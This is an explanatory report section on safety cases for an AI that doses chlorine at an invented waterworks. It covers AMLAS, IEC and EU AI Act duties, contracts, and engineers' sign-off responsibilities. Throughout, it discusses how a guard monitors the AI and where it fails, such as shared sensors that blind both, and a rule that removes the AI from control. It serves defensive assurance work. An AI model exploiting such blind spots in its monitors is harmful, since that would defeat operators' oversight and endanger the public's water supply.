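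The weakest part of the safety case is the claim that the guard is independent of the AI. The 3,000 test commands take ten seconds each, a little over eight hours in total, but they test the guard only when its sensor works. For the works to meet its target, no more than about one unsafe command in 210 may come from a fault that also blinds the guard. The engineers listed everything the AI and the guard share and estimated the figure at one in 1,000, but nobody has measured it. Even at the highest rate the case allows, the AI would give only about nine unsafe commands a year. If the guard stopped all nine, the works could conclude with 95% confidence only that such faults cause no more than 28% of unsafe commands.

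Since more testing won't settle this, the works could make a narrower claim. Mud is most likely to foul both sensors during a flood, so the works could switch to its fixed dose whenever the river floods. If the switch depends on a muddiness sensor, however, a stuck sensor will also prevent the switch, so a gauge that measures the river's level upstream would be a better trigger. The fixed dose would replace the AI's for about 2% of the year.

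### AMLAS stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building this kind of case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out version 1. That version still appears to be current, since the university's web page on the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mentions no later one. The 2025 paper applies its six stages to software that looks for stop signs from a self-driving car.

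In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements apply to the learned component. The stop-sign detector has to find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that last limit still allows a false sign about every three seconds, so the rest of the car has to compare several frames before it brakes.

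AMLAS takes the hazard analysis as given. If nobody at the waterworks has considered that the probe may be out of the water for cleaning, the later stages are unlikely to reveal the omission. York has a separate eight-stage method for the whole system, called SACE, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

**Stage 2, requirements.** The team turns those requirements into measures that developers can test, including at least one for performance and one for robustness. In the car example, the detector must score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, in every listed condition of rain, fog, light and damage. The team must then show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, because a detector can reach a high combined score while failing one of them.

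**Stage 3 covers the data**, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. In the car example, six features, such as rain and glare, have three or four levels each, giving up to 1,728 combinations. The fictional team finds that its pictures come from Germany and removes the signs that don't exist on British roads. It also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones.

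In the learning stage (Stage 4), developers log why they chose each type of model and each setting. If several candidates pass the internal tests, they also record why they preferred one, for instance because it had the best balance between missed signs and false ones.

**Stage 5, verification.** Testing must be independent of development and use data the developers haven't seen. This data should overrepresent difficult but realistic cases and doesn't need to be balanced, so at the waterworks it would come mostly from floods. Formal proof can supplement the tests, but Paterson and colleagues concede that it doesn't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

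In **stage 6 (deployment)**, the team lists its assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software libraries, then checks each one on the real system. The car's computer needs a lighter library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. Every later update must also go through this stage, and monitoring continues in service.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. If the dosing AI had instead learned by trial and error in a simulator, there would be no fixed data set to check. For such controllers, Imrie and colleagues replace the data sets with plans for training, testing and verification, and apply the four data criteria to the simulator. They also judge sequences of actions, which suits chlorine dosing because eight slightly high doses in a row may be harmful even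 if a single one is not.

One published application, the AI Clinician, resembles the waterworks example. It recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team found the scope and requirements particularly hard to define, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Other studies cover emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire detection by satellite.

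These studies are good evidence that engineers can apply the method, but they don't show that systems with an AMLAS case have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method. Their open questions include how to define precise measures for the safety requirements and how to keep the evidence valid once the system is running, and the operators of a waterworks would need answers to both.

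### What the standards accept

A supplier may say that its AI "meets the standard", so a reviewer needs to know which document the supplier means and whether it is finished. The table shows the status of each document in late November 2026. None of them is binding unless a law or contract makes it so.

| Document | Status | Position on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Published in 2010, current | Written before the new AI classes |
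| IEC 61508, third edition | Final draft | Covers one class of AI, and another with extra requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as a technical report | Background guidance on AI and functional safety |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Companion specification, which the IEC draft cites without a year | Extra requirements for the middle class |
| AMLAS | Published, version 1 | A method for building the argument |
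| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note | Not yet written |

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. That part introduces requirements on common-cause failures, which are the weakest point in the dosing case.

The three classes in the new edition in effect grade how well existing safety methods can handle the software. A neural network that nobody can read line by line is unlikely to be in class I. The wording varies between drafts from BSI, the British standards body, and one BSI text of the software part names class III in its scope as well as classes I and II. A supplier that claims to follow the third edition should therefore say which draft it used, which class its model is in, and why the model belongs in that class.

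Paterson and colleagues note that standards for nuclear energy and air-traffic control already require safety cases. But requiring a case doesn't settle what it may claim about a learned model. The cap on claimed reliability in the old British nuclear draft that Littlewood and Strigini cited would be a useful precaution for learned models too. In aviation, researchers have demonstrated a safety case that uses live monitoring for a neural network that steers uncrewed aircraft on the ground, but this work is not a certification rule.

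NIST plans a profile that adapts its AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. In their concept note of 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley promise practical, measurable steps and ask operators which existing rules need reinterpreting. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note, and no draft appears to have been published by late November. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

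Operators could easily confuse the profile with NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 November. The guide has a new introduction to water systems, but it covers how to secure OT, not how to judge an AI.

Operators can use the profile's ideas before it is finished. For example, the concept note mentions an "AI bill of materials", a list of everything a model is built from. Adding one would improve the dosing case.

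### Evidence chosen to fit the claim

Critics object that writing a safety case encourages engineers to look for confirming evidence. An engineer who has to show that a plant is safe starts with the conclusion and may explain away anything that doesn't fit.

The AMLAS paper's own example shows how easily this happens. One requirement is that the training pictures represent what the car's camera will capture. The fictional team used a different camera but argues that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. This may well be true, but the example includes no test of it. A sceptic would photograph the same signs with both cameras and compare the detector's results. York also promises on its web page that the method generates "a compelling and detailed safety case", although for some systems the right conclusion is that nobody can make one. AMLAS does, though, require the team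 to return to an earlier stage when a test fails.

An author could accurately describe the same trial at the invented works as "3,000 hours without an unsafe command" or as "one flood". Three floods a year take up 2% of the time there, so each lasts about 58 hours, and 3,000 hours would include about one. An author who wants approval will probably put the 3,000 hours on the first page.

Independent review is one reply to this criticism. It works best when reviewers can run their own tests, as when assessors used a GPS jammer on software that was said not to need GPS. A reviewer who sees only the documents the supplier selected can check the argument but not what is missing from it. Reviewers are also less independent if the supplier chooses and pays them.

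Authors can also be required to write down, for each claim, the best reason it might be false and what would settle the matter. For the guard, one such reason might be that mud fouls both muddiness sensors in the same way. The works could test that by keeping some floodwater from the next storm and leaving both types of sensor in it for a week. Authors may list only the objections they can answer, so the reviewer should add others.

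A third reply is to decide in advance which measurements would reopen the case. The dosing case allows one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, or 2.2 in an average quarter. Suppose the works reviews the case whenever the guard blocks six or more unsafe commands in a quarter. If the AI is no worse than the case allows, this will happen by chance at most about once in ten years. If the true rate is three times the limit, the first quarter has a 64% chance of triggering a review.

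Some unexpected hazards won't show up in measurements. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Engineers had to reopen its hazard analysis after deployment. One new hazard was that the AI could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. A doctor checking only whether the diagnosis was right would have missed this. Staff therefore need a way to report new hazards even when every measurement looks normal.

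### The reviewer's questions

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for AI in critical infrastructure: the time from detection to containment, whether people can understand the AI's outputs, resistance to attack, control of supply-chain risk, and readiness for incidents. The questions below cover these criteria and the quality of the evidence.

| Question | Answer that should stop deployment |
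|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim, and in which conditions? | "It is safe", with no failure rate or operating range |
| Who tried to prove the claim wrong? | Only the people who built the AI |
| How many separate extreme events did you test? | None, or only a total number of hours |
| What do the AI and its guard share? | A sensor both need, or nobody has made a list |
| How long does it take to contain a bad command? | Longer than the service can tolerate, or an estimate nobody has tested |
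| Does the evidence belong to this version, on this hardware? | It comes from an earlier version or the supplier's test computer |
| Can you reconstruct why the AI gave a particular command? | The logs don't record its inputs or version |
| How far could false readings move the output without an alarm? | Past the safe limit, or nobody has tried |
| What happens if the supplier or its cloud fails? | Staff have never run the fallback without them |
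| Which measurement would make you withdraw the AI, and who decides? | No measurement, or someone who needs the supplier's consent |

A single answer from the right-hand column is enough to keep the AI from being given control, however good the other answers are. "We don't know" has the same effect. The AI can usually keep giving advice while engineers deal with the problem, as long as staff check the advice against other evidence.

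A reviewer who asked about shared parts would have rejected an earlier design for the invented works, in which the guard and the AI used the same muddiness sensor. If the guard has its own sensor and the dose is fixed whenever the river gauge shows a flood, a reviewer could reasonably let the AI control the dose at all other times. The approval should cover only that version of the AI, and the reviewer should reassess the safety case after the first flood.

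## What engineers are responsible for in law and in their profession

No single company can keep all the promises in the safety case for the invented dosing example, because the firm that trained the model doesn't clean the sensors and the waterworks can't see inside the model. CISA compares this shared responsibility to renting a cloud service, where the customer and the supplier each look after part of the security. It advises operators to agree on the split with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any integrator (the company that connects the parts into a working system).

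### Dividing the work

The table gives one possible division for the invented works, with a typical way for a duty to get lost in each row.

| Role | Work | How a duty gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and states what kinds of water it has learned from | The statement is in a technical report that never reaches the works |
| Equipment supplier | Sells the model inside a dosing controller and sends updates | A routine software update contains a new model, and nobody tells the works |
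| Integrator | Connects the controller, sensors and guard, and sets the input checks | Loosens a check to stop false alarms, then leaves the project |
| Operator | Runs the plant, cleans the sensors, trains staff, maintains the fallback | Assumes the supplier is watching for drift |
| Safety engineer | Analyses hazards, sets the guard's limits, writes the safety case | Doesn't hear about changes the others make |
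| Independent assessor | Tries to prove the safety case wrong | Approves one version and has no contract to look at the next |

Suppose a developer reports that its model's training data included no water that was both very cold and very muddy. The supplier leaves this out of the manual because it considers it too technical. The integrator checks temperature and muddiness separately, and the operator assumes those checks cover anything dangerous. When a February flood brings such water, the treatment works sends out under-chlorinated water, although all four companies did roughly what their contracts required.

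Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. A court can't hold the system liable, so people have to take on its share of the responsibility. The simplest remedy is to assign each handover to a named person. In this case, someone at the works would have had to compare the developer's stated range with the integrator's checks and sign the result.

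The companies that develop large general-purpose models face a similar problem internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for these companies separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the works, the board could oversee the risk, the plant manager own it, the safety engineer monitor it, and the assessor provide the assurance. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money and access to information. The safety engineer, for example, would need access to the AI's logs to monitor it.

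### What to put in the contract

Some control equipment now comes with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore wants operators to negotiate, in particular, for disclosure of AI features, notice of defects, operation without the supplier's cloud, and control over switching the AI off. The wording matters because vague clauses are hard to enforce. The time periods below are invented.

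| Subject | Clause that is too weak | Clause the works can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI features | "May include intelligent functions" | A list of every AI feature, what it can change and where its model runs |
| Defects | Supplier reports security vulnerabilities | Supplier also reports, within 24 hours, any sign at any customer's site that the model gives unsafe doses |
| Offline operation | "Supports offline use" | Normal dosing for 30 days with the internet disconnected, tested before payment |
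| Switching off | Supplier disables the AI on request | Staff can switch it off at the controller, and no update can switch it back on |

The defect clause is the easiest to get wrong. Suppliers usually have a procedure for disclosing security flaws, but a model that under-doses cold, muddy water has a defect that isn't a security flaw. If one of a supplier's 200 customers discovers the problem during a flood, the other 199 need to know before they have a flood too.

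Contracts should also say whether the supplier may train on the plant's data, and who must help investigate an incident. A contract can't transfer all the risk. If the supplier limits its liability to one year's fee of $50,000 and a bad dose causes $2 million in damage, the works may have to bear the remaining $1.95 million.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. One group is defined by a list of uses, which includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that endangers them if it fails.

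The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system in this group must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Its operator must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a government has designated under the EU's 2022 resilience directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers that they have been designated, so a supplier may not know which rules its product has to meet. The guidelines suggest that operators ask for high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

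Examples from the European Commission's help desk show which AI systems the Commission would treat as high-risk. AI that adjusts traffic lights or senses water pressure is high-risk, but AI that forecasts electricity demand is not. AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast of imbalances can affect the stability of the grid, but sees no direct link to harm.

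AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is harder to classify. The Commission counts it as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only gives a human operator something to check, and much real software does both.

The invented dosing AI is also hard to classify. It fits the amended definition because chlorine prevents illness, so a failure of the AI would endanger people's health. But it fits poorly with the guidelines' focus on physical infrastructure, because a wrong dose harms people and leaves the pipes intact. A supplier could also try to avoid the category by marketing the AI as a way to save chlorine, since the amending regulation says systems meant only to optimise performance have no safety function. This wouldn't necessarily work, because the definition still covers components whose failure is dangerous.

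The European Commission says the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The works would be wise to treat its AI as high-risk, especially because its safety case already contains much of the evidence the Act requires.

### Who owes each duty, and from when

The Act mainly divides duties between the *provider*, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with this year's changes marked. The table summarizes the main duties.

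| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions; stop using the system if it becomes dangerous |
| Data | Use relevant and representative training and test data | Supply relevant and representative inputs, where it controls them |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
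| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the accuracy; design for errors and faults | Monitor the system in use |
| Serious incidents | Report to the national authority | Tell the provider at once, then the authority |

In the dosing example, the equipment supplier is the provider if it sells the controller under its own name, even though another firm trained the model. The Act requires the two firms to have a written agreement that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs. A works that builds its own AI is both provider and deployer.

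An operator can also become a provider without meaning to. Suppose the works buys an AI to schedule pumps and save electricity, a use that isn't high-risk, and an engineer then connects it to the chlorine pump. This changes the AI's purpose, so the works may have taken on all the provider's duties for a model it didn't train. Retraining can have the same effect if it goes beyond the changes the original provider planned for and assessed.

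The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so a works that wants no more than one dangerous failure in 20 years has to put that limit in the contract. The Act also doesn't require an independent assessor for infrastructure AI. According to the amending regulation, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems among the listed uses, and other providers check their own compliance. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a works with three floods a year, because staff may need to compare this year's floods with last year's.

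Serious incidents include those that lead to death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Once the provider learns of an incident, it normally has up to 15 days to report it, but only 10 if it involves a death and 2 if it involves such a disruption. A three-hour interruption to supply may not count as irreversible. The works should still report it to the supplier, since other customers may have the same model.

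The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| AI system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the machinery rules |

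The duties haven't changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. But a system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, the deadline to comply is 2 August 2030. One unit in use before the 2027 date exempts later units of the same type and model, so a supplier could install its first controller in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years.

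The exemption gives operators a reason not to update their AI. If the river changes, the dosing AI may need retraining, but a lawyer might advise against it because the new version could count as a significant change and lose the exemption. Engineers should be suspicious of any AI that is left unchanged for legal reasons while its accuracy falls.

Providers and deployers of any AI must already support their staff's understanding of it, but since July the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

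### The United States and Britain

The United States has no comparable federal law. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. It has no separate category for integrators or equipment suppliers, so their duties can easily be overlooked. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework's advisory board in January 2025. Operators can still use the framework's division of roles, but nobody enforces it, and CISA's guidance is also voluntary.

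The binding rules come from sector regulators and mostly concern the service a utility provides. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces reliability standards for the main power grid, and federal law limits contaminants in drinking water whether a person or an AI set the chemical dose. A 2022 law also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting major cyber incidents to CISA, under rules the agency has to write. A wrong dose from an AI that wasn't attacked would probably not count as a cyber incident, but the EU's reporting duty also covers malfunctions.

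The news site ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and treats the two as the same technology. In American contracts, a clause on "AI features" should therefore cover both terms.

Britain has no general AI law, so regulators apply older laws to AI. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts compare the cost of a precaution with the risk, and expect the employer to pay unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

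At the invented works, giving the guard its own muddiness sensor reduces unsafe doses from about one every ten years to one every 57. If the sensor costs £4,000, a company would find it very hard to defend leaving it out, and it couldn't blame the AI for the result. In England and Wales, supplying water unfit for people to drink is an offence in itself, although a company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence.

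British law can also hold engineers personally liable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employee to take reasonable care for the safety of others affected by their work. The EU AI Act's duties fall mainly on organisations, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its rules on high-risk systems.

### What the profession requires

Professional codes apply to individuals and often require more than the law does. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They may work only in areas where they are competent, and may not sign documents that fall outside those areas or that were not prepared under their direction and control. If someone overrules their judgment and this endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client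 and any other appropriate authority.

In Britain, the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering have a joint *Statement of Ethical Principles* with similar duties on competence and safety. Its principles also include drawing attention to hazards and supporting colleagues who raise concerns in good faith.

Suppose the river changes and a manager at the invented works wants to skip the 125-day trial of a new model. Under either code, the safety engineer should object in writing and explain what could happen. If the manager goes ahead and the water may become unsafe, the American code requires the engineer to take the matter further. British law protects workers from dismissal if they disclose a danger to health or safety in the proper way. A specific concern, such as "nobody has tested this version in a flood", is easier to act on than a general one.

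The American society's ethics board applied its code to AI in Case 24-02, a hypothetical case in which an engineer uses AI drafting software for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer gives the drawings only a quick check, and they turn out to lack required safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to stay in responsible charge of the work, but it didn't object to the software. The case is only a partial guide for the dosing AI, because an engineer can't check 105,120 doses a year the way they can check a drawing before anyone builds from it.

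Sign-off also differs between America and Britain. American states license professional engineers, who seal certain plans and can lose their licence for careless work. Many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers or utilities, so the people who built the dosing model may all be unlicensed. In Britain, anyone may use the title "engineer", though "Chartered Engineer" is protected. The law requires an engineer from an approved panel only for some tasks, such as certifying large reservoirs. An engineer who signs for the public's safety also answers to a body outside the company, so the signature carries more weight than a senior colleague's approval of a change, which Amazon reportedly began to require (Amazon denies this).

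### Signing for a model nobody can inspect

An engineer who refuses to sign for a neural network has good reasons. The American code forbids engineers from signing work done outside their direction and control, and nobody can check a network by reading it. CISA says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. Other people also stop checking once an engineer has signed, so a signature based on a guess can make a plant less safe.

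One view is that engineers have always taken responsibility for systems with parts they can't fully inspect, including human operators, by limiting the harm those parts can cause. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly conclude from recent international standards work that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

The second view works only if the signed statement is exact. For example, the engineer could sign this statement: "Whatever dose the AI requests, the guard will pass only doses that keep the residual between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/l, provided its sensor is working and its estimate of the chlorine the water uses up is accurate to within 0.2 mg/l." Another engineer can check that without examining the model's internals, whereas "The AI doses safely" would be a claim about the model itself.

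Even this statement is too strong, because the guard misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If all 12 of the model's commands each hour were unsafe, one would reach the pump about every three and a half days, so the engineer's signature would still depend on the quality of the model.

A small change to the design removes most of that dependence. The works already reviews the safety case if the guard blocks six unsafe commands in a quarter. Suppose the sixth also takes the AI out of control for the rest of that quarter. With a miss rate of *q*, the expected number of unsafe commands that get through before the sixth block is

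6 × q / (1 − q) = 6 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.006

per quarter, or about one in 42 years, however bad the model is. That meets the target of no more than one in 20 years. A model that performs as well as the safety case requires would rarely lose control by chance.

This figure doesn't include faults that blind both the AI and the guard, which the counter can't detect. The engineer is therefore mainly signing off on the sensors, the guard and the fallback, all of which people can inspect.

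This approach needs a simple, reliable check on every command. Chlorine dosing has one, but a language model's advice on restoring a damaged grid may not. An engineer should refuse to sign for a system that acts on such advice unchecked. The American code allows one engineer to sign for a whole project only if qualified engineers have signed for the parts they prepared. If nobody at the developer will sign for the dosing model, the documents should list its output as untrusted, and the works' engineer should sign only for a design that stays safe when that output is wrong.
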